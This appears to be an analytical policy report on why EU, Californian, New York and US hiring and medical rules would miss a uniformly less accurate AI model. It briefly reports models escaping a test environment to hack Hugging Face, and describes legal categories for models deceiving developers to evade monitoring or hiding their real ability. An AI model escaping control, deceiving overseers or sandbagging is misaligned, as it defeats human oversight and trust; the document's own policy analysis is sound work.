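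If it was the wrong ranking of that one call, the company would have to report the death, just as it would have had to report a similar death under Model A. The draft lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, and treats one as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition which "otherwise would have been easily identified". The comparison is with a doctor who had not been misled, not with an earlier version of the system.

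If the malfunction was the drop in accuracy, the company would have to consider whether the caller would have survived if accuracy had stayed at 80%. In every 100 calls, Model A ranks 20 wrongly and Model B 22. Only two of Model B's 22 errors, or about 9%, come from the decline, and nothing in the record of a call shows whether it was one of the two. The general formula is:

share of errors due to the decline = (new error rate − old error rate) / new error rate

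The draft accepts a probable cause as well as a certain one. If "probable" means more likely than not, the share of errors due to the decline has to exceed 50%. That happens only when the error rate more than doubles, which for Model B means more than 40 wrong calls in 100. A decline that adds 2,000 errors in 100,000 calls would therefore not be the probable cause of any one error. Article 73 itself refers to a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, which may be a lower standard, but it would be generous to count 9% as a reasonable likelihood.

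The company could investigate further by giving the same call to Model A. Suppose the models disagree on ten calls in every 100, as in the earlier example of paired tests, with only Model A right on six and only Model B right on four. Model A would then have avoided six of Model B's 22 errors, or 27%, and the company could identify each of them. But Model B also avoided four errors that Model A would have made, and the people who benefited do not appear in any incident report. If the models had been equally good, each being the only one right on five calls, Model A would still have avoided five of Model B's 20 errors, or 25%. A few investigations of this kind could not distinguish a decline from an ordinary change of model.

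The provider does not have to explain the error in its report. It needs only a likely link between the system and the harm, and it must report by the deadline in any case. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the draft, it must tell the authority before making any change that could interfere with the inquiry, including a software update to the component involved. The company would therefore have to tell the authority before returning to Model A, so that investigators could still examine the system that made the mistake.

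### Reports without a denominator

The draft describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns. Suppose the emergency-call system handles 100,000 calls a year, and one wrong ranking in 1,000 leads to death or serious harm. The authority would receive about 20 reports a year under Model A and 22 under Model B. The yearly number would typically vary by four or five by chance alone. If one year of each model were compared, Model B would have fewer reports than Model A about 35% of the time.

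An authority with only these reports would need about 28 years of data on each model to have an even chance of finding a significant difference. It would also have to know how many calls the system handled, because Model A would produce 22 reports too if a busy year brought 110,000 calls. Article 73 does not require providers to include the number of calls in their reports, although an authority can request it during an investigation.

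The company could find the decline much faster with its monitoring data. Checking about 5,100 randomly chosen calls from each model's period would give it a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and the system handles that many calls in less than three weeks. The comparison would need care, because a winter with a lot of influenza might bring harder calls than the summer before. Giving both models the same calls would avoid that problem and require fewer calls.

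Evidence of the decline is therefore likely to be in the provider's files under Article 72, while the authority receives reports of individual accidents under Article 73. An unusual cluster of reports might lead the authority to request the files. But with Model B there would probably be no cluster, and each report would describe a kind of mistake the authority had already seen with Model A.

### The same definition for general-purpose models

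Article 55 extends incident reporting to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to the passage quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and stated that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

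Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the term's meaning for models has to come from elsewhere, and it refers providers to the code of practice and to its own guidelines on general-purpose models. In effect, the Commission applies the harms listed for systems to models that may be several steps away from the person harmed.

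This fits a uniformly worse model even less well than the original definition did. Someone can check whether a high-risk system performs as stated, because it has a specific purpose and a declared accuracy. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single accuracy figure. Its developer may publish benchmark scores, but a score on programming problems doesn't commit the developer to any level of accuracy on emergency calls. The developer may also never hear of the accident, because the customer deals with the company that sells the emergency-call system.

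Reporting to one office makes it easier to connect errors across products. If hiring software, a tutoring program and an emergency-call system all ran on Model B, national authorities would each see a few seemingly unrelated errors, while the AI Office could see that the products shared a model. The code of practice also expects providers to include a root cause analysis and any related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, which is closer to reporting a rate than anything in Article 73. But providers send this information only after a serious incident, and if Model B is simply weaker, they will have little to report about the cause.

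Even some dramatic incidents don't fit the definition neatly. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not make future ones reportable. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. The incident had a date, a victim and an obvious sequence of events, which a two-point decline lacks.

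### What the postponement means for Article 73

The Omnibus postponed the core rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The rules could therefore take effect before there is an agreed way to measure accuracy.

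The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, treats the relevant articles differently.

| Articles | Part of the Act | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 | Chapter III | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 72, 73, 79 and 82 | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |
| 55 | Chapter V | 2 August 2025 |

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives that date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 73 therefore probably has practically nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. The same goes for monitoring under Article 72 and for the power over compliant systems in Article 82. Article 79 already has some effect, because authorities can also use it against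 prohibited systems and those that break the Act's transparency rules.

Even if an authority could identify today's high-risk systems, their providers would generally not yet have to report incidents, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the Chapter III rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This makes it hard to argue that providers must already report under Article 73 because the legislators could have postponed it too and Annex III describes the systems clearly enough. Article 55 is unaffected, and the providers of the most advanced models have to report serious incidents now.

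The exemption could also outlast the postponement. Suppose the company launches its emergency-call system with Model A in October 2027 and switches to Model B a year later. If the switch is a significant change in design, the system loses its exemption and the company must comply in full, as it would if Model B were better than Model A. If accuracy falls to 78% through twenty small savings, each may be too minor to count as a significant change, and the system could keep its exemption. Because the company built the system for public authorities, it would then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

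## Incident reporting in California and New York

A single death can make an incident serious under the EU's definition. California and New York use narrower definitions and apply them only to the developers of the largest models.

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A smaller Model B could fall below California's threshold. In the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

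### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report four kinds of incident. The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required | Why Model B does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies the weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | The provider made the change itself |
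| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Its errors do their harm separately |
| The developer loses control of the model | Death or bodily injury | The provider can still direct it and switch it off |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | It deceives nobody |

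Amendments to the bill limited some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so the law leaves out some alarming events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Model B in each category

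Model B could do harm on the scale of a catastrophe, but the law would not count it as one because it counts only the harm from a single incident. Suppose Model B makes 100 million decisions as serious as the ranking of emergency calls, and one error in 1,000 leads to death or serious injury. Its two million extra errors would then kill or seriously injure about 2,000 more people than Model A's errors would. That is about 40 times the law's threshold, but the harm would be spread over about 2,000 separate incidents.

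Even one large accident might not qualify, because the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If an engineer relied on a wrong calculation from Model B and a bridge collapsed, killing 60 people, the model would have done none of these things.

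SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the phrase usually refers to a model that escapes its restrictions or acts against instructions. If getting 22% of answers wrong meant that nobody fully controlled a model, the same would be true of Model A at 20%.

In two of the categories, whether a decline must be reported depends on its cause. If an intruder altered Model A's weights so that its accuracy fell to 78%, and someone was injured as a result, the developer would have to report it. A model that hid its real ability from its developer might count as deceptive. If the provider simply releases a weaker model, the state gets no report, even though users get the same poor answers.

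### What the state receives and can do

A developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the section of the law reproduced by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to state how many people used the model or how often it had failed before.

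Cal OES must review these reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES does not have to review what they send. The reports are exempt from public records law. Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

SB 53 gives California little power to act on an AI incident report. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) that the law does not authorise Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a follow-up. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, but the law gives nobody the power to order a repair or a return to an earlier model.

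### Safety frameworks and false statements

Some duties under SB 53 apply even without an incident. A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a breach can also cost up to $1 million. If a developer promises in its framework that safeguards will never become weaker, and its new model refuses fewer dangerous requests, the developer may have broken state law.

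This duty is harder to apply to a decline in ordinary accuracy. The law defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer can leave accuracy out. A developer could promise never to release a less accurate model, but the state might not be able to enforce that promise because accuracy is outside the definition. The developer also has a good reason not to make the promise, since breaking it could lead to a penalty.

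Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for large developers, their assessments of catastrophic risk. Model B would need one if it were large enough, but the developer would not have to state its accuracy or compare it with Model A.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A claim that Model B is as accurate as Model A would be false, but it isn't about any of these subjects.

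Model B's lower performance might matter legally if the developer used it to monitor its other models. Suppose the developer stated that its monitor caught 80% of dangerous actions, as part of its case that the risk of catastrophe was low, when Model B caught 78%. The attorney general would have to show that the difference of two percentage points was material. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

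Large developers must also send Cal OES quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the institute notes that developers have to submit only the assessments they choose to conduct. A developer that never tested Model B as a monitor would have nothing to submit about its decline.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines essentially the same four types of critical safety incident as California's law, so Model B falls outside them for the same reasons.

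New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own report each year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the penalties are for breaking the rules on disclosure and safety frameworks, not for offering a worse model.

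The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a critical failure of a model's technical or administrative controls, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the failure was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. A sharp fall in refusals of dangerous requests might have met this description, but a two-point fall in accuracy would not have.

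AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legal minimum for accuracy would be a detailed rule and could soon be out of date.

### The plan to widen California's definition

On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and others like it, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One proposed change was to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

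The recommendations appeared two days after the deadline. They include wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Regular testing against a standard could reveal a weak model before an accident. But these would be safety standards, and even an accuracy standard would miss Model B if the state set the minimum at 75%.

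The Institute for Law & AI proposed more detailed changes, which would make several events reportable even if nobody is harmed, including a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and any disruption of critical infrastructure. The last category might cover a few of Model B's errors, since the developer would have to report any that caused even a short power cut. But Model A would also cause some power cuts, and Cal OES would still not know the denominator.

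Developers would also have to report near misses, which are usually more common than accidents. If near misses were ten times as common and the company in the emergency-call example reported them all, the authority would need less than three years of reports on each model instead of 28. However, the institute seems to mean near misses for disasters, not a wrongly ranked call that a dispatcher corrects in time.

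A catch-all would cover any other incident that, in the developer's opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. This is the proposal most likely to reveal a broad decline. A provider that ran the pooled test on Model B, and knew that emergency services relied on the model, might well form that opinion. But a provider that never ran the test would have no opinion to report, and one that had chosen the weaker model to save money could decide that a two-point decline was immaterial, or that a decline is not an "incident" at all.

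Large developers would file quarterly reports on each kind of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research, whether or not an incident had occurred. They would also tell Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level last reported. Model B's lower ability would usually look like a reduction in risk. The reports would probably show the decline only if Model B monitored other models or did safety research, and the developer had measured how well it did so.

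The institute also wants Cal OES to have the power to compel records and testimony and to direct a developer to investigate particular questions. The agency could then find out how often each model had failed and have both tested on the same questions. That would be the best way to prove a decline, but Cal OES would first need an incident to investigate.

### Events or rates

The institute prefers observable events because they give developers legal certainty. A company can establish whether its model carried out a cyberattack, but it can be much less sure whether a model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the present rule on deception requires.

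This choice means a gradual or general decline can go unreported, however much harm it does, because no particular event starts the 15-day period.

But a rule can be objective without depending on an event. For example, a rule could require a developer to report whenever a replacement model scored at least one point lower than its predecessor on a fixed set of 20,000 questions. If chance affected each question independently, Model B would trigger this rule about 99% of the time, and a replacement as good as its predecessor would trigger it less than 1% of the time. If the errors of the 40 tests had a correlation of 0.1, the rule would catch Model B about 87% of the time and produce a false alarm for an equally good replacement about 13% of the time.

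The state would also have to choose the questions and keep developers from training on them. Cal OES, an emergency agency, would receive reports about many models that had not endangered anyone. These are good reasons to deal with escapes and cyberattacks first, but they do not make a rule about rates unworkable.

### What is law in December 2026

The executive order and the recommendations have not changed SB 53's definition. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for new AI safety bills (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

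A bill to do this, AB 1, followed on 7 December. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would revise the sections on critical safety incidents, place independent evaluators inside frontier companies and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Evaluators with permanent access might notice a decline that no incident had revealed, but AB 1 is still a proposal.

California has passed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to assess AI models for safety and risk. Officials have until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria, which will help determine whether these organisations consider ordinary reliability.

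No federal law appears to override the state rules. The Governor of California objected in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that a presidential order of December 2025 "threatens to preempt state laws". But a president cannot cancel a state law by order alone, and Newsom still complained of inaction by Congress in his order of September 2026. In November, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026).

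The White House has started to build its own reporting system. In October, its AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The practices that three federal agencies published that month are voluntary. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with federal reporting standards in place of the state's if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent and intended to address catastrophic risk.

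## Bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires audits of some hiring software even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas under the California and New York State laws, developers report incidents after they happen. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor checks whether a tool's results differ between groups of applicants, but not how well it picks people.

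### How a bias audit works

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, which covers *automated employment decision tools*. These tools use AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics to help with hiring and promotion, according to DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). DCWP counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who gives the score the same weight as several other criteria needs no audit.

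The auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool moves 30% of men and 24% of women forward, the women's ratio is 0.8. The final rule (DCWP, 2023) requires these figures for the sex, race and ethnicity categories that employers report to the federal government. Auditors must also cover combinations, such as Hispanic women.

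When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants in the sample, and compares those shares in the same way. If the tool marked everyone ten points too low, the median would also fall by ten points and the ratios would stay the same.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each category. It doesn't have to publish anything about how its hires performed. Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the employer has to ensure an audit has been done and give the required notices. An employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would comply with the law, although it would also give rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

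### A random tool and a useful one

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply to a company, and half of each group could do the job well. One tool picks 20% of each group at random. Another recognises capable people fairly well but favours Group 1.

| | Random tool | Useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from Group 1 | 100 of 500 | 115 of 500 |
| Selected from Group 2 | 100 of 500 | 85 of 500 |
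| Impact ratio for Group 2 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Capable people among the 200 selected | 100 | 160 |
| Capable people selected from Group 1 | 50 of 250 | 92 of 250 |
| Capable people selected from Group 2 | 50 of 250 | 68 of 250 |

The random tool has a perfect ratio but no value. The useful tool's ratio would normally draw scrutiny, and it should, because equally capable people have a 37% chance of selection in Group 1 and a 27% chance in Group 2. Even so, capable people in both groups do better with the useful tool than with the random one, which gives each of them a 20% chance.

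A uniformly worse model is even harder to detect in an audit. Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of 500 applicants, and half of each group is capable. Model A judges 80% of both capable and unsuitable applicants correctly, so it selects 200 capable and 50 unsuitable people from each group. Model B judges 78% correctly, so it selects 195 capable and 55 unsuitable people from each group. Both models select exactly half of each group, so the ratio between the groups' selection rates stays at 1.0 and every published rate is the same, even though Model B wrongly rejects five more capable people from each group.

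### The federal rule on proving that a test works

An older federal rule, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), does require employers to show that a test predicts job performance, but usually only after the test has put a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the guidelines jointly with three other federal agencies.

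The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required workers to have finished high school or to pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both disadvantaged black applicants, an effect lawyers call *disparate impact* or adverse impact. The Court held that such a practice could be unlawful even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

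Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The familiar figure of 0.8 comes from this rule of thumb. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If a tool picked 200 of the 1,000 applicants at random, without fixing the number from each group, one group's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about 7% of the time.

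An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should look for the part responsible and validate it. The most direct kind of validation study compares people's test scores with a measure of their work, such as output, error rate or a supervisor's rating. The test normally passes if a relationship that strong would occur by chance no more than one time in twenty.

That is a modest standard, since a correlation of about 0.2 is enough with 100 workers and 0.04 is enough with 2,500. At a correlation of 0.04, the scores account for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but a test with a large adverse impact is subject to close review if its support is a weak result from a large sample.

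The employer with the useful tool would therefore have to show that it works or replace it with something that removes the adverse impact and is "as job related as possible". An employer using the random tool or Model B would not have to show anything, since the guidelines require no validity study where there is no adverse impact. An employer that had validated Model A might even rely on the old study after switching to Model B, because the guidelines set no fixed point at which a study goes out of date.

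### The federal position in December 2026

The Trump administration is dismantling this rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines were unlawful. The office argued that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It also objected to the burden of validation, counting 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

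Under the new interpretation, tests are presumptively job-related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. If a tool disadvantaged a group and predicted nothing, the employer would have to produce evidence under the guidelines that the tool worked, but under the new interpretation it might only have to point out that the tool was meant to measure aptitude, which is a plausible reason to use it.

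The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders object that it relies heavily on one justice's solo opinion and contradicts decades of Supreme Court decisions. The statute still requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and applicants can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their results even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

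The EEOC's disparate impact guidance is still in effect, but the commission plans to rescind it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent its proposal to the White House for review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The commission does not appear to have issued the rule by early December.

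The federal government has kept a broader standard for its own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management removed the guidelines from its regulations but still requires agencies to use job-related methods based on a sound analysis of the job. That requirement applies whether or not a disadvantaged group is found, so in principle it would rule out the random tool.

The commission has also voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 8 December 2026). This could be a problem for New York City, whose audit rule refers to the categories employers are "required" to report. The city could argue that the rule still means the old categories, but it would be safer to list them in the rule.

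### Levelling down

If a law regulates only the gap between groups, employers can comply in two ways. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10% of capable men and 14% of capable women. Its developer could make it better at judging women, but it would be much easier to reject, at random, about 4% of the capable men it would have accepted. Both error rates would then be 14%, but the tool would be no better at judging women.

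Philosophers call this *levelling down*. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell found that many standard methods for making algorithms fair close gaps by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They also found that researchers in the field rarely measure or report enough to justify levelling down.

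*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow et al., 2022) found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers less accurate for all groups, with the largest losses in the groups that had done best. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari et al., 2023) tested several popular methods with a measure that includes both how well each group does and the gap between groups. The methods did no better than a simple baseline, and their apparent gains in fairness on older measures hid a decline for the best-served group. These studies show that levelling down happens readily, but neither tested commercial hiring software, so they do not show that employers in New York are doing it.

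An employer could easily raise its impact ratio by filling some places by lottery. If the company with the useful tool did this for 26% of its places, the ratio would rise from 0.74 to 0.8, but the number of capable people selected would fall from 160 to about 144. More people would be selected from Group 2, which the ratio is supposed to protect, but the number of capable people selected from that group would fall from 68 to about 63.

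When a hiring tool rejects a capable applicant, someone else gets the job, whereas nobody gains when a hospital's software misses a tumour. So levelling down in hiring partly redistributes opportunities instead of destroying them, though the capable applicants who are rejected and the employer still lose.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose "levelling up", which sets a minimum level of performance for every group. If the city required tools to select at least 25% of the capable applicants in each group, the random tool would fail and the useful one would pass. But a fixed standard doesn't distinguish between models that both meet it, and Model A and Model B would both meet a minimum of 75%.

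### Who checks quality for the people rejected

It may seem unfair to criticise a discrimination law for ignoring the quality of hiring tools. Legislators passed these laws because employers had excluded people for their race or sex, and a tool that picks applicants at random doesn't do that. American employers are generally free to hire badly, and a regulator that checked how well every interview question predicted job performance would be intolerable. Employers also have good reason to check their tools themselves, because they pay the people they hire.

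This last point is convincing for the random tool. A company would soon notice if half of its new staff couldn't do the job. But it would have difficulty noticing that 78% of the people selected under Model B are capable, instead of 80%. As with the emergency calls, it would need to assess about 5,100 people selected under each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few employers hire that many people for similar jobs.

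Employers see when they have hired the wrong person, but they rarely learn that someone they rejected would have been excellent. If they have plenty of good applicants, such rejections do them little harm. Most of the harm falls on the applicant, who isn't the software company's customer. Applicants can't compare versions of the tool or choose a different one, and they usually can't tell that it misjudged them.

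If only one employer used a poor tool, a capable applicant could try elsewhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions become a more serious moral problem when many employers use the same system, because it can exclude the same people everywhere. Like a monitor with a blind spot, Model B would repeat its mistakes. If five companies used it, all five would wrongly reject the same capable applicant up to 22% of the time, which would almost never happen if their tools made independent mistakes.

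There is a case for having someone other than the employer check the accuracy of hiring software, at least for widely used tools. The EU AI Act will require high-risk hiring systems to be appropriately accurate, but New York City's Local Law 144 has no such requirement. The city could add one without abandoning the law's purpose by requiring employers to publish evidence of validity alongside the impact ratios. Small employers would struggle to produce this evidence, but software companies could pool results from many customers.

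### Compliance and the new state laws

Few employers publish the audits the law already requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audits and 13 with notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest broke the law, didn't use such tools, or decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The published ratios are probably not a fair sample, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

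The city has done little to check whether employers comply. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Better enforcement should lead employers to publish more impact ratios, but it should not produce any figures on accuracy.

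Other states have relied more on telling applicants about the software. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when using AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone further by requiring users of high-risk systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, two months before the law was due to take effect (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that concentrates on notices, records and human review. It generally applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

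Under the new law, if a tool materially influences a decision to reject someone, the employer must describe the tool's role to that person, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. An applicant whom Model B wrongly rejected might then get a person to review the decision, without anyone first having to find a fault in the model or show that it disadvantaged a group. But a reviewer who saw one application at a time would still have no reason to think the model had become worse, even after correcting several decisions.

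## Medical devices: trend reports and registries

A person who reviews rejected job applications one at a time cannot see that a model has become worse. Doctors have the same difficulty with a single failed hip implant or missed diagnosis, which may just be bad luck. Some medical rules therefore require counting failures across thousands of patients and acting on the rate. Where no such rule applies, a weak tool can stay in use for years, as one hospital warning system did.

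### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation that compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in more than 38,000 hospitalisations. The usual measure for such a model is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

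At the alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of other patients, according to Patient Safety Solutions. If 7 patients in every 100 have sepsis, it would flag about 2 of them, along with 16 of the 93 who don't. This fits MedCity News's (2021) report that nearly a fifth of all patients set off an alert. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, said the model added very little to what clinicians were already doing.

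Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. A model can therefore match its maker's figure under one definition of sepsis and fall far short of it under another.

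The model's performance also depended on the hospital. In outside evaluations, the first version's scores ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

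Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such software. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that treated sepsis alarm software as a medical device, but the agency does not appear to have ordered Epic to correct or withdraw the model. Epic replaced the model voluntarily. The second version, released in November 2022, uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to fit its own past patients.

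*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The new version's results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old one.

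The new version still has serious weaknesses. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients. The study also left out up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

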